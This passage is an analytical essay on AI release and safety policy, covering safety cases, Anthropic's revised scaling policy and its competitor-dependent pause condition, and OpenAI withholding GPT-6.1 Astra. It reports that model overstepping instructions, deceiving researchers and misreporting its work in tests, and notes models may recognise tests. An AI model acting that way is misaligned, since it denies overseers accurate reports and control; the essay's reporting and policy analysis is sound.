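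A safety case can also fail because its writers have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance plane that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. An outside reviewer is one remedy. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was low but disputed what Anthropic had told the public about the threshold. A company's own staff may be slow to make that kind of correction. The reviewer needs access to the evidence, and readers who cannot see that evidence still have to trust the reviewer.

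### Policies that help at any level of risk

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible. They therefore recommend making society more resilient, for example by protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, and helping defenders use AI to find flaws in software. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on these policies.

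Suppose a programme to repair small firms' software costs $10 million a year and prevents $15 million in losses from ordinary cybercrime. It is worth having even if AI doesn't make attacks more common, and worth more if AI doubles them. A government has to predict how much the programme will cost and how much crime it will prevent, but it can check those predictions within a year or two.

Release decisions are rarely like this. Suppose withholding a model would sacrifice $500 million in benefits and rule out a possible catastrophe that would do $100 billion in damage. Withholding it is worthwhile only if the chance of the catastrophe is above half a per cent, and well-informed people's estimates of AI risk fall on both sides of that figure. The government should still fund the repair programme, but that does not show whether the company should release the model.

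A government that adopts only policies worthwhile at the lowest estimate of the chance of catastrophe also acts as if the higher estimates were wrong. If the chance is really 10 per cent, better software and incident reports may be far too little.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Under its original policy, Anthropic would pause development if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before it could put the required safeguards in place. To apply this rule, Anthropic had to assess its own models and safeguards, but it did not have to know what anyone else was doing. Williams and Freund describe the commitment and its replacement in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

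That changed with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix. The latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August risk report when Zinner checked in November.

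The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, it may only hand the lead to a careless one. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause if several well-funded leading developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

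Critics say the new policy breaks a promise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that it abandons commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a person who takes significant responsibility for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The same person accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer promise.

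The new condition adds a forecast. To know whether it has a significant lead, Anthropic must estimate how good its rivals' models are now and how good they will be by the end of a pause. It cannot test models that its rivals have not released. METR found that Anthropic had trained three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a rival that looked only at Anthropic's public models would have overestimated its own position. Anthropic can make the same mistake if, for example, it believes it is four months ahead but the nearest rival has an unreleased model three months better than its public one. The lead is then only one month, and a two-month pause would put Anthropic behind.

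If every developer adopted the condition, it could also excuse nearly all of them from pausing, because only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that including rivals' expected releases in the baseline for marginal risk could similarly lead each company to act recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires. Mathur reports that the six-week delay announced in November was not a response to any incident, and that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei also wants legislation to control the pace of development that would let regulators block training or release when the risk was unacceptable. If a law bound every American developer, none of them would have to guess whether the others would slow down, though they would still have to guess about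 developers abroad.

### Judging a model by its conduct

In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond the tasks they gave it, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

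OpenAI's stated reason for holding the model back only required predicting that a model that exceeded its instructions in tests would do the same for customers. That requires little extrapolation, because the model is the same and many of the tasks are similar. OpenAI had rivals to worry about too, but its stated reason did not depend on how far ahead it was, how many criminals there are, or what will happen in the next century.

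Predicting that a model will behave well is harder than predicting that it will behave badly. If a model deceives researchers in two tests out of 100, they know that it sometimes deceives people. If it passes all 100, it might still deceive people up to about 3 per cent of the time, or it might have recognised the tests. Poor conduct is therefore a better reason to withhold a model than good conduct is to release one. OpenAI relied on the weaker kind of evidence when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By then it had also resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

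Nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it, just as nobody can find out whether the attack that a preventive war was meant to stop would have happened. OpenAI gave up less by withholding the model than a government does by going to war, because its customers kept the older Astra and waited less than two months for a newer one.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since few businesses want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. That reason may not apply to misuse, because a model that helps a few criminals may still suit every other customer. The company's own tests of the model's conduct may also find nothing wrong with it.
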